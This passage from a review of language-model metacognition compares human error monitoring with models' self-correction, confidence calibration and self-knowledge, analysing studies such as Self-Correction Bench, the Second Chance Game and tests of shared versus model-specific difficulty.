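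### Penalties and scored probabilities

When a test counts only right answers, a wrong answer costs no more than an abstention, so a model should always guess. Kalai and colleagues proposed in 2025 to score wrong answers below abstentions. If a right answer earns one point and an abstention earns nothing, the penalty that makes answering worthwhile only above a probability t is:

penalty for a wrong answer = t / (1 − t)

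For example, a threshold of 75% requires a three-point penalty. Ackerman's game without a teammate had a one-point penalty, which gives a threshold of 50%.

A penalty gives only a yes-or-no decision at one threshold, while a proper scoring rule can use the whole stated probability. Nel (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?*, calculated Brier scores, where lower is better, for five models on 300 yes-or-no questions from a prediction market, all resolved after the models' training data ended. Always predicting a 40% chance of "yes", the actual share of "yes" outcomes, would have scored 0.24. Only Claude Opus 4.5 did better, at 0.227. The others scored from 0.339 to 0.433, with GPT-5.2 the worst.

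GPT-5.2's score is probably misleading. Nel asked for the probability of "yes", and GPT-5.2 gave a value below 50% only once. If it had answered "yes" to nearly every question, it would have got about 40% right, but its accuracy was 65.3%. It must often have answered "no" and then given its confidence in that answer. Under the Brier score, a correct "no" with 90% confidence then receives a penalty of 0.81 instead of 0.01. Nel told the models to be well calibrated but offered no points for it, and used the score only to evaluate the answers afterwards.

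### Incentive or instruction

A person who bets £10 may lose the money, but a penalty stated in a prompt has no later effect on a language model, because its weights do not change during the test. The model may still choose as if the penalty mattered, because its training text contains many examples of people responding to stakes and its developers trained it to follow instructions. Or it may treat words such as "high risk" as an instruction to sound cautious. Servajean and Servajean's experiment cannot distinguish these explanations, because both predict a shift away from the risky answer.

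Numerical stakes could help separate the effect of the payoff from the effect of the wording. If an experimenter multiplies every gain and loss by 1,000, the best choice stays the same, so a model that becomes more cautious is responding to how serious the stakes sound. A three-point penalty for a wrong answer and an instruction to answer only when more than 75% sure also call for the same decisions. If a model abstains much more often under one description than the other, the wording is affecting it as well as the payoff. Wording can have a large effect, as it did when Kumaran and colleagues rephrased their prompt for Gemma.

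Another test would use even stakes, where a bet wins or loses the same amount. A model that maximises its points on two-choice questions should then bet high every time. If it bets low on the answers it is least sure of, it is using the bet to report its confidence rather than to maximise points. It would earn fewer points, but the experimenter would learn more from its bets about which answers to check.

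## Detecting and correcting errors after an answer

In the tests described so far, the experimenter always asked for the judgement, whether as a rating, a bet or a choice. People also catch errors without being asked. A typist who hits the wrong key often reaches for backspace before looking at the screen. Language models sometimes do something that looks similar when they write "Wait, that's wrong" in the middle of a solution. The speed of people's corrections is good evidence that they are not simply doing the task again, but that possibility is much harder to rule out for a language model.

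### How people catch their own errors

In the 1960s, Patrick Rabbitt had people choose quickly among ten responses. They corrected their errors without feedback, and according to *Performance Monitoring Applied to System Supervision*, outside cues did not change how quickly they did so. That review gives a correction rate of 100%, while *Errors and Action Monitoring* cites Rabbitt for the claim that people correct most errors.

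In a later experiment described in *Errors and Action Monitoring*, correct responses took 382 milliseconds on average, but corrections came only 179 milliseconds after the error. Muscles become active at least 70 milliseconds before a key press registers, so the corrections began within about 110 milliseconds of the errors. That is probably too little time to look at the signal again and make a new choice.

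In 1993, Gehring and colleagues described the error-related negativity (ERN), a brain signal that scalp electrodes pick up as a brief negative voltage around the time of such errors. Most studies use the flanker task, in which people name the middle letter of a string such as SHS under time pressure. *Metacognition in human decision-making* reports that error rates on these mismatched strings can exceed 20%. The ERN appears within 100 milliseconds of an error. A positive wave called the error positivity (Pe) peaks 200 to 400 milliseconds after the error.

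Yeung, Botvinick and Cohen proposed in 2004 that the ERN arises because the brain keeps processing the stimulus after the response. Suppose a person wrongly presses "left" when the activation for "left" is 0.7 and the activation for "right" is 0.2. Their product, 0.14, is a simple measure of conflict. As more evidence arrives, the activations might change to 0.5 and 0.6, which raises the conflict to 0.30. After a correct response, further evidence would support the response already made. The activations might change from 0.7 and 0.2 to 0.8 and 0.1, and the conflict would fall to 0.08. The brain can therefore detect an error from a rise in conflict after the response, without a separate record of the right answer.

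A smaller version of the ERN also follows some correct responses, especially to mismatched strings, which fits this account. But *Updating the relationship of the Ne/ERN to task-related behavior* describes a continuing debate with conflicting results. *Confidence predicts speed-accuracy tradeoff for subsequent decisions* lists two other explanations: the ERN may reflect a mismatch between the intended and actual response, or an outcome worse than expected.

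The Pe is more closely related than the ERN to what people report. *Neural and behavioral traces of error awareness* found a larger Pe after errors that people noticed than after errors they missed. The evidence on whether the ERN also depends on awareness is mixed. In *Neural evidence accumulation persists after choice to inform metacognitive judgments*, people reported their errors as soon as they noticed them. After the choice, a brain signal built up in the same way as the signals that lead to a first decision, and how fast it built up predicted how soon people reported the error.

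Boldt and Yeung (2015) linked these error signals to graded confidence. People rated each choice on a scale from "certainly wrong" to "certainly correct", and the Pe grew steadily as they became more certain they had made an error. *Understanding neural signals of post-decisional performance monitoring* points out that a signal of uncertainty alone would have been largest in the middle of the scale. Error detection and confidence ratings may therefore come from the same judgement, with detected errors at its low end. The signal may also be shared across tasks. *An Automatic Domain-General Error Signal Is Shared across Tasks and Predicts Confidence* reports an error signal common to a visual and an auditory task, although the auditory task produced no clear ERN.

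### Slips and errors of knowledge

Further processing can correct an error only if it favours the right answer. In the flanker task it usually does, because people know the rule and can see the letters. Their errors are slips, in which they respond before the evidence is complete. But if a person believes that Sydney is the capital of Australia, thinking for another second produces the same belief, so nothing conflicts with the answer. People also miss many errors when the evidence is poor, and experimenters produce unnoticed errors by blurring or masking the stimulus.

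Language models can make both kinds of error. Random sampling sometimes picks an unlikely token, so the model may continue from a wrong number even though it assigned the right one a much higher probability, which resembles a slip. If the model has learned a popular misconception, the wrong answer is the most probable one every time. When a study includes both kinds of error, the amount of self-correction it measures will depend on the proportion of each, as it would in a study of people.

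### Asking a model to revise its answer

In 2023, Huang and colleagues tested whether models could improve their reasoning by reviewing their own answers. Without outside feedback, it did not help. Simple arithmetic shows how this can happen even if the model fixes some errors:

change in accuracy = share wrong × share of errors fixed − share right × share of right answers spoiled

Suppose a model gets 80% of questions right, and asking it to reconsider fixes 20% of its errors but spoils 5% of its right answers. Its score stays the same, because it gains and loses four points. If it had started at 95% right, the same rates would lower its score by 3.75 points, because it would have fewer errors to fix. A program with access to the correct answers could avoid the loss by asking for revision only after errors. Without such help, revision depends on the model's metacognitive sensitivity, because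 the model must be able to tell which answers to leave alone.

Since then, developers have trained models to correct themselves. Kumar and colleagues did this with reinforcement learning, and DeepSeek-R1's developers rewarded a model for correct final answers. Reasoning models such as DeepSeek-R1 write out long solutions in which they often stop, reject a step and try another. This has clearly made their final answers more accurate, but reflection doesn't always help. Liu and colleagues cite a study by Lu and colleagues in which reasoning models stated falsehoods with high confidence and reinforced their errors through flawed reflection.

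### Errors that models correct for others

A model that leaves an error uncorrected may not know the right answer, or it may know it but fail to use it. Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, separated these possibilities by inserting the same error in two places. In one condition, the error stood in the user's message. In the other, it stood at the start of the model's own reply, and the model continued from there. The errors ranged from answers like "1 + 1 = 3" to faulty steps in long mathematical solutions. The measure is the share of the model's ability to correct errors that disappears when the error is in its own turn:

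blind spot = 1 − (accuracy with the error in the model's turn / accuracy with the error in the user's turn)

A model that reached the right answer 80% of the time in the user condition and 20% in its own turn would have a blind spot of 75%. The average blind spot across 14 open models without reasoning was 64.5%. Claude Sonnet 4, one of the few commercial models that let the experimenter write the start of a reply, had a blind spot of 41.4%.

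Adding the single word "Wait" after the error removed most of the blind spot, reducing it by 89.3% on average. The table shows how often models recovered from an error in their own turn:

| Model without reasoning | No addition | With "Wait" | Reasoning version |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 56.7% | 90.2% | 90.8% |
| phi-4 | 32.5% | 70.1% | 70.7% |
| Qwen3-32B | 4.5% | 79.3% | 89.4% |
| Qwen3-235B | 32.8% | 85.6% | 87.6% |

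Tsui traces the blind spot to training data. In the usual collections of example conversations, the typical reply contains no words such as "wait" or "hold on", because people prefer polished answers. In two large collections of text from reasoning models, the typical example contains 30 to 170 such words. When Tsui trained Llama-3.1-8B on 5,306 examples from one of these collections, its blind spot shrank by 76%. The training probably taught the model a habit of correcting errors rather than new mathematics, since more than 98% of the examples were not mathematical but most of the test problems were.

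The position of the error also changed the models' activations. In two models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, Tsui averaged the difference between the two conditions and then shifted the activations towards the user condition. The models then corrected more of the errors in their own turn, while a random shift of the same size had little effect. Adding "Wait" hardly moved the activations in this direction, so it must work in some other way.

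The results show that models often fail to use knowledge they have, but the results are weak evidence about error detection. Every item contained an error, so the benchmark measures hits but not false alarms. A model that solved every problem again after "Wait" would score as well as one that had noticed something wrong. The two conditions also differ in whether the model has to respond. It must reply to a user's message, and a wrong claim there is an obvious thing to address, but in its own turn it has apparently already answered and can stop. Tsui acknowledges that the design changes the speaker and the position in the conversation together, and so limits the claim to conversational role.

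The effect was much smaller for errors that models had made themselves. When Tsui showed models their own uncorrected errors in a user's message, they caught only 4.3% to 10.8% of them. Tsui treats this as a minimum for the share of errors they had the knowledge to catch. Even that may be slightly too high, because models often change their answers when only the wording of the prompt changes, and some of those changes will be corrections by luck. The models may have missed the other errors because they lacked the knowledge or because the problems were too hard for them in either condition. The 64.5% figure does not mean that models could fix most of their own mistakes if those mistakes were presented differently.

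### Showing or hiding the first answer

Experimenters can't make a person forget an answer, but they can delete one from a model's conversation. Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025) did so in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change of Mind* to separate the effect of an answer from the effect of the knowledge behind it. Gemma 3 12B chose between two possible latitudes for a city, and the researchers recorded its confidence from the token probabilities. In a second prompt, they either showed the model its first answer or replaced it with "xx". They also gave it either the answer of a fictional second model with a stated accuracy between 50% and 100%, or no advice. Gemma then made its final choice.

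An ideal observer would combine its first confidence p with the adviser's accuracy q. If the adviser disagrees:

new confidence in the first answer = p(1 − q) / [p(1 − q) + (1 − p)q]

With p = 80% and q = 70%, confidence should fall to 63%, so the observer should keep its answer. It should switch only when q is higher than p. The last column of the table shows how far Gemma's final confidence in its first answer was from the ideal.

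| Advice | First answer | Answers changed | Difference from ideal confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Hidden | About 12% | 0 points |
| None | Shown | 0% | +21 points |
| Agrees | Hidden | Almost none | +5 points |
| Agrees | Shown | 0% | +9 points |
| Disagrees | Hidden | 85.0% | −30 points |
| Disagrees | Shown | 39.2% | +9 points |

(The 12% follows from the reported averages.)

Seeing its own answer made Gemma more confident even without any new information. When the answer was hidden and the adviser disagreed, Gemma lowered its confidence about 2.6 times as much as an ideal observer would have, but its response to agreement was close to ideal. An adviser with 50% accuracy on a two-choice question provides no information, yet Gemma usually switched its answer if its initial confidence was below 77%. For an adviser with 70% accuracy, this threshold was 96%. When the answer was visible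 and the adviser disagreed, the two biases partly cancelled out, so Gemma's confidence was only 9 points too high.

In an easy task, choosing which of two numbers was even, the researchers replaced Gemma's first answer with the wrong one. Gemma changed the wrong answer 74.5% of the time, compared with 8.8% for its real answers. It must therefore have processed the question again rather than just copying the visible answer, although it still kept a quarter of the obvious errors. The bias toward keeping a visible answer also disappeared when the prompt attributed that answer to another model. Gemma then changed 33.2% of its answers, about as many as when the answer was hidden (31.3%). GPT-4o and o1-preview also changed their answers less often when they could see them.

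Gemma's confidence in its first answer predicted whether it would change that answer. This held even without advice and with the first answer hidden, so the model was not inferring its confidence from its earlier reply. But part of this relationship requires no monitoring, because the researchers sampled answers randomly, and a second random sample will differ from the first more often when the two options are almost equally probable.

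### The same answer in a different role

Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, directly measured how attribution affects confidence. They put an answer to a four-choice question in either the model's turn or the user's message, then asked the model how likely the answer was to be correct. In six open models, average confidence was higher when the answer was in the model's turn, by 16 percentage points with the P(True) method, 18 for stated percentages and 27 for verbal ratings from "very low" to "very high". GPT-5.2 showed the same pattern, with differences of 8, 11 and 22 points.

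Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues call this an "ownership bias", but the models had not chosen most of these answers. The experimenters put each of the four options in the model's turn, one at a time, so at most one could be the answer the model preferred. The effect therefore comes from the answer's role in the conversation, not from authorship. At least for stated percentages, the wording also changed, from "your answer" to "the answer".

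They recommend moving a model's answer into a user message before asking for its confidence. This improved calibration, but almost anything that lowered confidence would have done so, because confidence was too high. Only one of the four options is right, so confidence across them should add up to 100%, but the average totals ranged from about 198% to 315% when the answer was in the model's turn and from 135% to 243% when it was in the user's. The main measures do not show whether the change also helps separate right answers from wrong ones. The plots suggest it might, because some wrong answers received almost no confidence in the user's message but up to 60% in the model's turn.

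These findings also make it harder to compare how a model judges its own answers with how it judges those of others. If its own answers appear in its own turn and another model's answers appear in the user's message, a difference in confidence may come only from the format.

### The Second Chance Game

In the experiments on changing one's mind, a model could succeed by working out the best answer again. Ackerman designed the Second Chance Game so that this strategy fails. The model is given a question from an earlier test without the answer it gave. It is told that its answer was wrong, whether or not it was, and that it must choose a different one. To succeed, the model has to work out what it would have said and then avoid it. The Delegate Game tests whether a model knows how likely it is to be right, while this game tests whether it can predict its own answer.

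Models often change their answers for no good reason, so Ackerman needed a baseline. In a control version, the prompt says that the response was "lost in transmission" and asks the model to choose again. The score compares the two versions:

score = (change rate when told "wrong" − change rate when told "lost") / (1 − change rate when told "lost")

A model that changed 20% of its answers in the control version and 50% in the game would score 30/80, or 0.375. Many models scored above zero, and newer and larger ones tended to do better. But even the best changed their answers only about half as much as they should have.

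A model could also raise its score without anticipating its answer. Ackerman considered three such strategies and looked for evidence against each in the multiple-choice results of 12 models:

| Strategy | Evidence against it |
|---|---|
| Choose at random | On questions it first got wrong, the model does better than chance |
| Choose an implausible option | When it changes its answer, it usually moves to the option that was second most probable in the first test |
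| Add random noise to the choice | Its answer probabilities are no more spread out than in the first test |

Nine of the 12 models changed their answers more often than in the control version on the science questions, and ten did on the factual questions. All of these models did better than chance on the questions they had first got wrong, so none was choosing at random. Several did not reliably move to their second choice and might have been picking implausible options. Others, including Grok 3 and Qwen 3, moved to their second choice but had more spread-out probabilities, so noise could explain their changes. Only GPT-4.1, GPT-4o and GPT-4o Mini passed every test on both sets of questions.

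The noise test may be too strict. The game gives the model an odd conversation with a missing answer, which could spread out its probabilities even if it is anticipating its answer. However, the control conversation is just as odd, and it did not spread out the probabilities of most of these models.

One result doesn't fit the idea that the models replay their earlier choice as a person might. A person who is sure what they said can avoid it every time, while a person who has no idea will avoid one of four options 75% of the time by luck, so certainty should make a change more likely. In every model, though, uncertainty in the first test made a change more likely, and the overall change rates were well below 75%. A simpler mechanism would fit better, in which the word "wrong" may lower the probability of the currently strongest option, changing the answer only when that option's lead is small.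 The model would then be suppressing its preferred answer without representing it as something it had said.

The three tests also do not address a rival explanation. If a question has one tempting wrong answer, anyone told that an unseen answer was wrong might guess which one it was. An experimenter could check this by telling the model that the hidden wrong answer came from another model. If the model avoided its own earlier answer just as often, the game would show that it can predict a likely answer, but not that it has special knowledge of itself. Kumaran and colleagues found that changing the attribution in this way removed the effect of a visible answer, but none of these studies tried it with a hidden one.

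Predicting an answer and avoiding it may also be separate abilities. In the Delegate Game, Grok 3's output sometimes included a prediction of its own answer, which often matched its earlier answer on the short factual questions. But in the Second Chance Game, it changed its short answers no more often than in the control version.

### Monitoring or solving the problem again

A person who catches a slip after 110 milliseconds is using processing that was already under way. By the time a language model writes "Wait", its answer is part of its input text. The model can check that answer as it would check anyone's, by solving the problem again and comparing the results, which is useful but requires no self-knowledge. Most of the results above fit this description, including the recoveries after "Wait" and Gemma's corrections in the even-number task.

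A model also has something like a trace of its earlier choice. In a standard transformer, the type of network behind most language models, the activations just before the answer determine how probable each answer is, and later steps can use those activations. They could compare the answer the model favoured with the one that appears, much as one account of the ERN proposes that the brain compares intended and actual responses. This comparison could detect an error introduced by sampling, but not a wrong answer that the model favoured. It would also work for an error that an experimenter had typed into the model's turn, because the activations depend only on the text so far and the model keeps no separate record of having chosen the answer.

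To tell these two processes apart, an experimenter has to change the trace and leave the text alone:

1. Find questions that the model sometimes gets right and sometimes wrong when asked repeatedly, which keeps difficulty constant.
2. Ask the model to keep or retract its answer with a single token, which leaves no room to work through the problem again in writing.
3. Run the same question with a hint that makes the model favour that answer more strongly, and save the activations from just before the answer.
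4. Insert these activations into the run without the hint, where the question and answer read exactly as before.

If the model now retracts the answer less often, its judgment depends on the trace of its earlier preference. If it retracts the answer just as often, it is probably judging the text afresh. A second hint that alters the activations about as much without affecting the preference would show whether any disturbance has the same effect.

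Researchers without access to the activations can run a weaker test by giving the model's answers to a second model that is equally accurate on the task. Both models should see the answers in the same role and with the same wording. If the second model catches the first one's errors just as well, the first model has shown no advantage from having made them. If the first model does better, the advantage could come from the trace or from a better grasp of these particular questions, so both models would also need to judge the second model's answers.

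## Separating knowledge of one's own ability from cues in the question

Asher Koriat argued in 1997 that people use cues to judge how well they know something, rather than sensing the strength of the memory directly. Some of these cues are in the material, such as how closely the two words of a pair are related, and an onlooker could use them equally well. But an onlooker can't observe the cues that arise in the person's own mind, such as how easily an answer comes up.

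A cue from a person's own experience can still mislead them. In 1992 Lynne Reder and Frank Ritter had people practise arithmetic problems and decide very quickly, for each problem, whether to recall the answer or calculate it. When a new problem combined familiar numbers with a different operation, people tended to choose recall, although they had never learned the answer, because the familiar numbers made them feel they knew it. A language model could make the same mistake about a composer's first piano teacher if its training text mentioned the composer thousands of times but never named the teacher.

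For language models, the most troublesome cues are those that make a question hard for everybody. *When Does Confidence Reveal Problem Difficulty?* (2026) distinguishes confidence, which describes one model and its response, from difficulty, which describes a question and depends on a whole population of solvers.

### A high score without self-knowledge

Suppose models A and B answer the same 100 questions:

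| Number of questions | Model A | Model B | Score for shared difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | Right | Right | High |
| 10 | Right | Wrong | Middle |
| 10 | Wrong | Right | Middle |
| 20 | Wrong | Wrong | Low |

A reports the score in the last column as its confidence. The score is the same for both models and contains no information specific to A.

A has 70 right answers and 30 wrong ones, which makes 2,100 pairs of one right and one wrong answer. The right answer has the higher score in 2,000 of these pairs, and the other 100 are ties, which count as half. A's type-2 AUROC is therefore 2,050/2,100, or about 0.98. On the 20 questions where the models differ, every score is the same, so the AUROC is 0.5.

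Perfect self-knowledge would raise A's AUROC on the full set only from 0.98 to 1, a gain that an experiment on ordinary questions could easily miss. An outsider who predicted that A would be right exactly when B was right would reach an AUROC of 0.76 on the full set but would be wrong on all 20 disputed questions.

### A shared sense of difficulty

Moran and Whiting (2026), in *LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition*, tested how much of models' confidence is shared in this way. They asked 20 models, from Claude 3 Haiku to GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, to say yes or no to whether they could answer each question correctly without further help. The models attempted the questions separately. The six benchmarks covered general knowledge, academic subjects, legal contracts, two levels of competition mathematics and scientific programming.

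As in the Delegate Game, an ordinary correlation between two models' yes-or-no answers cannot reach 1 if one model says yes more often than the other, even when they agree perfectly about which questions are harder. Moran and Whiting instead used the tetrachoric correlation, which assumes that each model has a hidden level of confidence, normally distributed over the questions, and says yes when that level exceeds the model's own threshold. The tetrachoric correlation is the correlation between the two models' hidden confidence levels that would produce the observed number of questions to which both say yes. It is 1 when the models agree perfectly about which questions are harder, even if their thresholds differ.

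They then used factor analysis, which finds the pattern across questions that accounts for as much of the variation in the models' hidden confidence as possible, then repeats this for the variation that remains. If 20 models shared exactly the same sense of difficulty, the first factor would account for all the variation. If their confidence were unrelated, each factor would account for about 5%, apart from sampling noise.

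Moran and Whiting did the same with the models' right and wrong answers, so they could check whether the questions that models were confident about were also the ones they got right. The last two columns show the correlation between confidence and correctness for all questions and for contested ones, where between 10% and 90% of models answered yes and between 10% and 90% were right.

| Benchmark | First factor | Second factor | Correlation with performance, all questions | Correlation, contested questions |
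|---|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge (SQuAD) | 55% | 29% | 0.59 | 0.23 |
| Academic subjects (MMLU-Pro) | 48% | 17% | 0.38 | 0.19 |
| Programming (SciCode) | 37% | 18% | 0.28 | 0.15 |
| Contracts (LegalBench) | 36% | 31% | 0.04 | −0.03 |
| Olympiad mathematics (Omni-MATH) | 36% | 21% | 0.43 | 0.08 |
| Competition mathematics (MATH) | 25% | 12% | 0.21 | 0.00 |

A single factor describes general knowledge and academic subjects fairly well, but it describes the legal questions poorly because their second factor is almost as large as the first. Moran and Whiting argue that second factors are partly artefacts. A model that answers yes to nearly every question reveals little about how it ranks the questions, so its correlations are noisy and seem to add a factor. On Omni-MATH and SciCode, the estimated tetrachoric correlations could not all be correct at once, and Moran and Whiting treat the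 factor analysis as exploratory for all three mathematics and programming benchmarks.

The shared sense of difficulty was most accurate about questions that almost every model got right or almost every model got wrong. Some of the fall in the last column occurs because leaving out the easiest and hardest questions narrows the range on both scales, which lowers any correlation. On the legal questions, however, there was almost no correlation even with all the questions included.

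Apart from this shared factor, the models differed mainly in how readily they said yes, and this tendency was usually consistent across benchmarks. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) found large differences of this kind among six models in a task about an author's age, with average confidence ranging from about 62 to 88 on a 100-point scale. Within each model, confidence had little connection with correctness. The correlation was 0.12 for Claude Fable 5 and negative for Gemini 3.1 Pro, Grok 4.5 and GPT-4o. Because DeepSeek V4's ratings hardly varied, a rating of 88 was better evidence that DeepSeek V4 had given it than that the answer was right.

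### Whether confidence describes the model or its peers

Although a shared factor dominates, the remaining variation could contain some private information. Moran and Whiting looked for it by comparing models in pairs. For each question, they subtracted model B's correctness from model A's and did the same for confidence, so each difference was 1, 0 or −1. They then calculated Kendall's τ, a rank correlation, between the two lists of differences. A positive τ means that the more confident model tends to be the one that is right.

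In the example of the 100 questions, suppose A answers yes when the shared score is high or middle, and B answers yes only when it is high. Their confidence then differs only on the 20 disputed questions, and A is more confident on all of them. A is right on ten of these and B on the other ten, so τ is 0. If each model instead answered yes exactly when it was going to be right, τ would be 1.

Covariances show why shared difficulty cancels out:

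own = cov(A's confidence, A's correctness) + cov(B's confidence, B's correctness)

crossed = cov(A's confidence, B's correctness) + cov(B's confidence, A's correctness)

covariance of the two differences = own − crossed

If A's confidence predicts B's correctness as well as it predicts A's, and the same holds for B's confidence, the result is zero.

The average τ was 0.037 for general knowledge, 0.025 for Omni-MATH and 0.072 for MATH. Moran and Whiting compared these values with τ from shuffled data, in which each model's confidence stayed paired with its own correctness but the questions no longer matched between models. Shuffling keeps the own terms and removes the crossed ones. On every benchmark except MATH, the real τ was well below the shuffled one, so the crossed terms must be substantial, which means that a model's confidence contains a good deal of information about how other models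 will do.

The small positive values that remained could come from differences in ability. Suppose B can't answer any of the questions and always reports that it can't. Every term involving B is then zero, which leaves only the link between A's confidence and A's correctness, including the part that comes from shared difficulty. Moran and Whiting therefore restricted the comparison to models of similar accuracy, and τ fell to about zero on every benchmark except MATH.

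They conclude that they found no evidence of knowledge specific to each model. This conclusion is too strong for weak effects, which the analysis could miss. A model with 55% confidence and one with 95% confidence may both answer yes, so much of the difference in confidence is lost. Restricting the analysis to similar models also leaves fewer pairs to compare. The results make a strong private signal in yes-or-no answers unlikely, but a finer measure could still reveal a weak one.

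In another test, they asked a single model the same yes-or-no question 20 times with random sampling and used the share of yeses as its confidence. In six of seven cases, this predicted the model's correctness less well than the average of all the models' single answers did. For Claude 3 Haiku on general knowledge, the AUROC was 0.75 for the average and 0.62 for the model's own confidence. For GPT-4o on MMLU-Pro, both were 0.63. An average over many models contains less noise than one model's confidence, so it could predict better even if each model knew something about its own ability. A better test would be whether adding a model's own confidence to the average improves the prediction.

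### Reasoning models that solve the problem first

The exception in mathematics came from models trained to reason at length. When Moran and Whiting asked only whether they could solve a problem, these models often tried to solve it first and based their answers on the attempt. A simple program flagged a response as an attempt if it had at least three of five features: phrases such as "which gives", mathematical notation, words for calculation steps, numbered steps, and a length of more than 120 words. The researchers tuned the program by inspecting samples and had no labelled set to test it on.

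The positive τ came almost entirely from pairs of one reasoning model and one model without reasoning training, where the median τ was 0.129. Pairs of the same type showed no reliable effect. A model that has just worked through a problem has evidence that a model answering immediately lacks, so its confidence is a retrospective judgement even though it was asked for a prospective one.

Moran and Whiting exclude such judgements by definition, because they want to know whether a model can assess an ability without using it. This makes sense for a company deciding which model to send a problem to, since an attempt costs about as much as an answer. But someone who already has the answer has no reason to ignore evidence from the attempt.

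It is less clear why pairs of reasoning models showed no effect. Moran and Whiting say they would expect this if both models were computing. But if one model's attempt had failed and it had noticed, its confidence should have been lower than the other's. Perhaps these models rarely noticed their failures, or perhaps they solved so many of the same problems that too few were left to show a difference.

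### Questions on which the models disagree

Ashuach and colleagues looked for private information in models' activations instead of their answers. They trained probes to predict whether a model would be right, one on that model's own activations and the others on the activations of different models that read the same question. On the full test sets, the model's own activations had no consistent advantage. For factual questions, only Gemma-2-9B's own probe beat the best probe trained on another model's activations, and in mathematics no model's did. Gemma's activations were also the best outside source for predicting whether the other models would be right, so they may simply represent questions better.

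The researchers then tested the same probes on the questions where the two models' results differed. They did not retrain the probes on these questions, because each model's label is the opposite of the other's, so a probe could have learned to predict the other model's result and reverse it.

On these disputed questions, probes of a model's own activations did better than outside probes in all nine combinations of three models and three factual question sets. Ashuach and colleagues describe the advantage as about 5%, meaning 5% of the gap between the best outside probe's AUROC and a perfect score of 1. When they added a larger model, Qwen3-32B, as another outside source, the advantage ranged from 0.015 to 0.034 in AUROC, and seven of the nine differences remained statistically significant. These figures are averages over the layers. With the best layer for each probe, the advantage was 0.03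 to 0.08.

The models' own probes were also close to chance on the disputed factual questions. The published figures imply average AUROCs of about 0.50 to 0.57 on these questions, compared with roughly 0.74 to 0.80 on the full sets. Most of what makes a probe succeed on an ordinary test set therefore helps little when models disagree.

Even this small advantage may overstate what a model's own activations add. Suppose B's activations reveal perfectly whether B will be right. A probe trained on them to predict whether A will be right will learn to follow this signal, because the two models usually agree. On the disputed questions, the probe will then be wrong every time, like the outsider in the example. A probe trained on A's own activations can therefore do better even if those activations contain only information about shared difficulty. This requires some model to have a private signal.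 Since all three models had an advantage over the better of two peers, at least two of them probably have one.

The advantage was near zero in the early layers and became reliably positive about a quarter to two-fifths of the way through the network. Early layers mostly represent the wording of the question, so this pattern is consistent with a signal that comes from recalling facts. But part of the signal came from familiar names. When the researchers reduced each question to its names and nouns, probes on the model's own activations kept between 54% and 75% of their above-chance performance on the three factual sets. This resembles Reder and Ritter's result, although a name's familiarity can differ between models.

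In mathematics, a model's own activations had no advantage even on disputed problems. On MATH, its own probe scored on average 0.004 to 0.011 lower than the best outside probe. On GSM1K, a set of school-level word problems, outside probes often did better, but each pair of models had only 142 to 216 disputed problems. Ashuach and colleagues suggest that the structure of a mathematical problem determines its difficulty for every model, while whether a model has learned a particular fact depends more on its own training.

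### Fame and knowledge of the fact

Familiar names matter for stated confidence too. *Do Models Know Why They Changed Their Mind?* (Jeripity Venkata, 2026) compared the fame of a question's subject with the model's knowledge of the fact. The 200 questions came from a large collection, 100 about the subjects with the most Wikipedia page views and 100 about those with the fewest. Eight versions of current and older models saw a document with a wrong answer and rated their confidence from 1 to 5. For most of them, Jeripity Venkata also knew from an earlier study whether the model had answered the question correctly without the document.

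Fame and confidence correlated at 0.31 overall. This came entirely from the gap between the two groups, because models typically gave famous subjects a 5 and obscure ones a 3. Among the obscure subjects, confidence was unrelated to page views (−0.005) but had a correlation of 0.134 with knowing the fact, which explains about 2% of the variation in confidence. If the models knew half of these facts and their ratings were roughly normally distributed, that would correspond to an AUROC of about 0.58.

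This is close to comparing two equally obscure botanists, where only knowledge of the particular fact can make confidence differ. Among the obscure subjects, models with lower confidence were also more likely to accept the false answer from the document, while the subject's fame did not predict whether they accepted it.

However, the result doesn't show privileged access. Some facts about obscure people are easier than others for every model, such as a nationality guessable from a surname. Like Ackerman's regression controls in the Delegate Game, this comparison removes the effect of a known cue but not of shared difficulty. A model that knows the answer will also notice that the contradicting document is wrong, so its rating may reflect that conflict as well as its knowledge. In one condition, the model rated the document rather than its own knowledge, which may have weakened the correlation.

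### Confidence after the answer at equal difficulty

In *Confidence Comes from Experience*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) had four models solve tasks from nine benchmarks, including academic questions, programming and multi-step tasks in simulated environments. They measured confidence only after each task, when the model reflected on its solution and stated the probability that the solution was correct.

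To hold difficulty constant, the researchers compared a model's right and wrong answers only between tasks that the same number of the other three models had solved.

| Benchmark | AUROC, all tasks | AUROC, equal difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| SuperGPQA (graduate-level questions) | 0.67 | 0.68 |
| BBEH (reasoning puzzles) | 0.69 | 0.65 |
| OlympiadBench (mathematics and science) | 0.85 | 0.75 |
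| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 0.70 | 0.66 |
| MMMU-Pro (questions with images) | 0.77 | 0.73 |
| ScienceWorld (simulated experiments) | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| AppWorld (tasks in phone and web apps) | 0.72 | 0.70 |
| SWE-bench (software repairs) | 0.77 | 0.72 |
| Average | 0.77 | 0.74 |

Counting how many of three other models answer a question correctly gives only four levels of difficulty, so questions at the same level can still differ in difficulty. Suppose each model independently gets 90% of easy questions and 30% of hard ones right, and there are equally many of each. A model whose confidence is higher for easy questions but doesn't otherwise vary has an AUROC of 0.81. Comparing only questions that the same number of other models got right lowers this to 0.63 instead of 0.5, because some easy and hard questions get the same count by chance. With 20 other models, easy and hard questions would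 almost never get the same count, and the AUROC would fall to about 0.50.

The confidence that Zhang and colleagues measured fell much less than this, from 0.77 to 0.74. Difficulty that other models share therefore probably explains only a small part of that confidence. The drop was larger on OlympiadBench, where hard problems may be hard for all four models.

The model could also have based its confidence on the solution itself, which any competent reader could check. The researchers did not have a different model judge the same solutions, so the 0.74 shows that confidence tracks whether a particular attempt succeeded, but not that the model judges its own attempts better than another model would.

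They also gave each model a record of its own past results on similar tasks, which raised the AUROC at equal difficulty to 0.79. In a related test that did not hold difficulty constant, replacing a model's record with another model's record for the same tasks lowered the AUROC by 0.03 to 0.06 on five of six benchmarks. The record therefore contains some information specific to that model, but an outsider with the same record could use it too.

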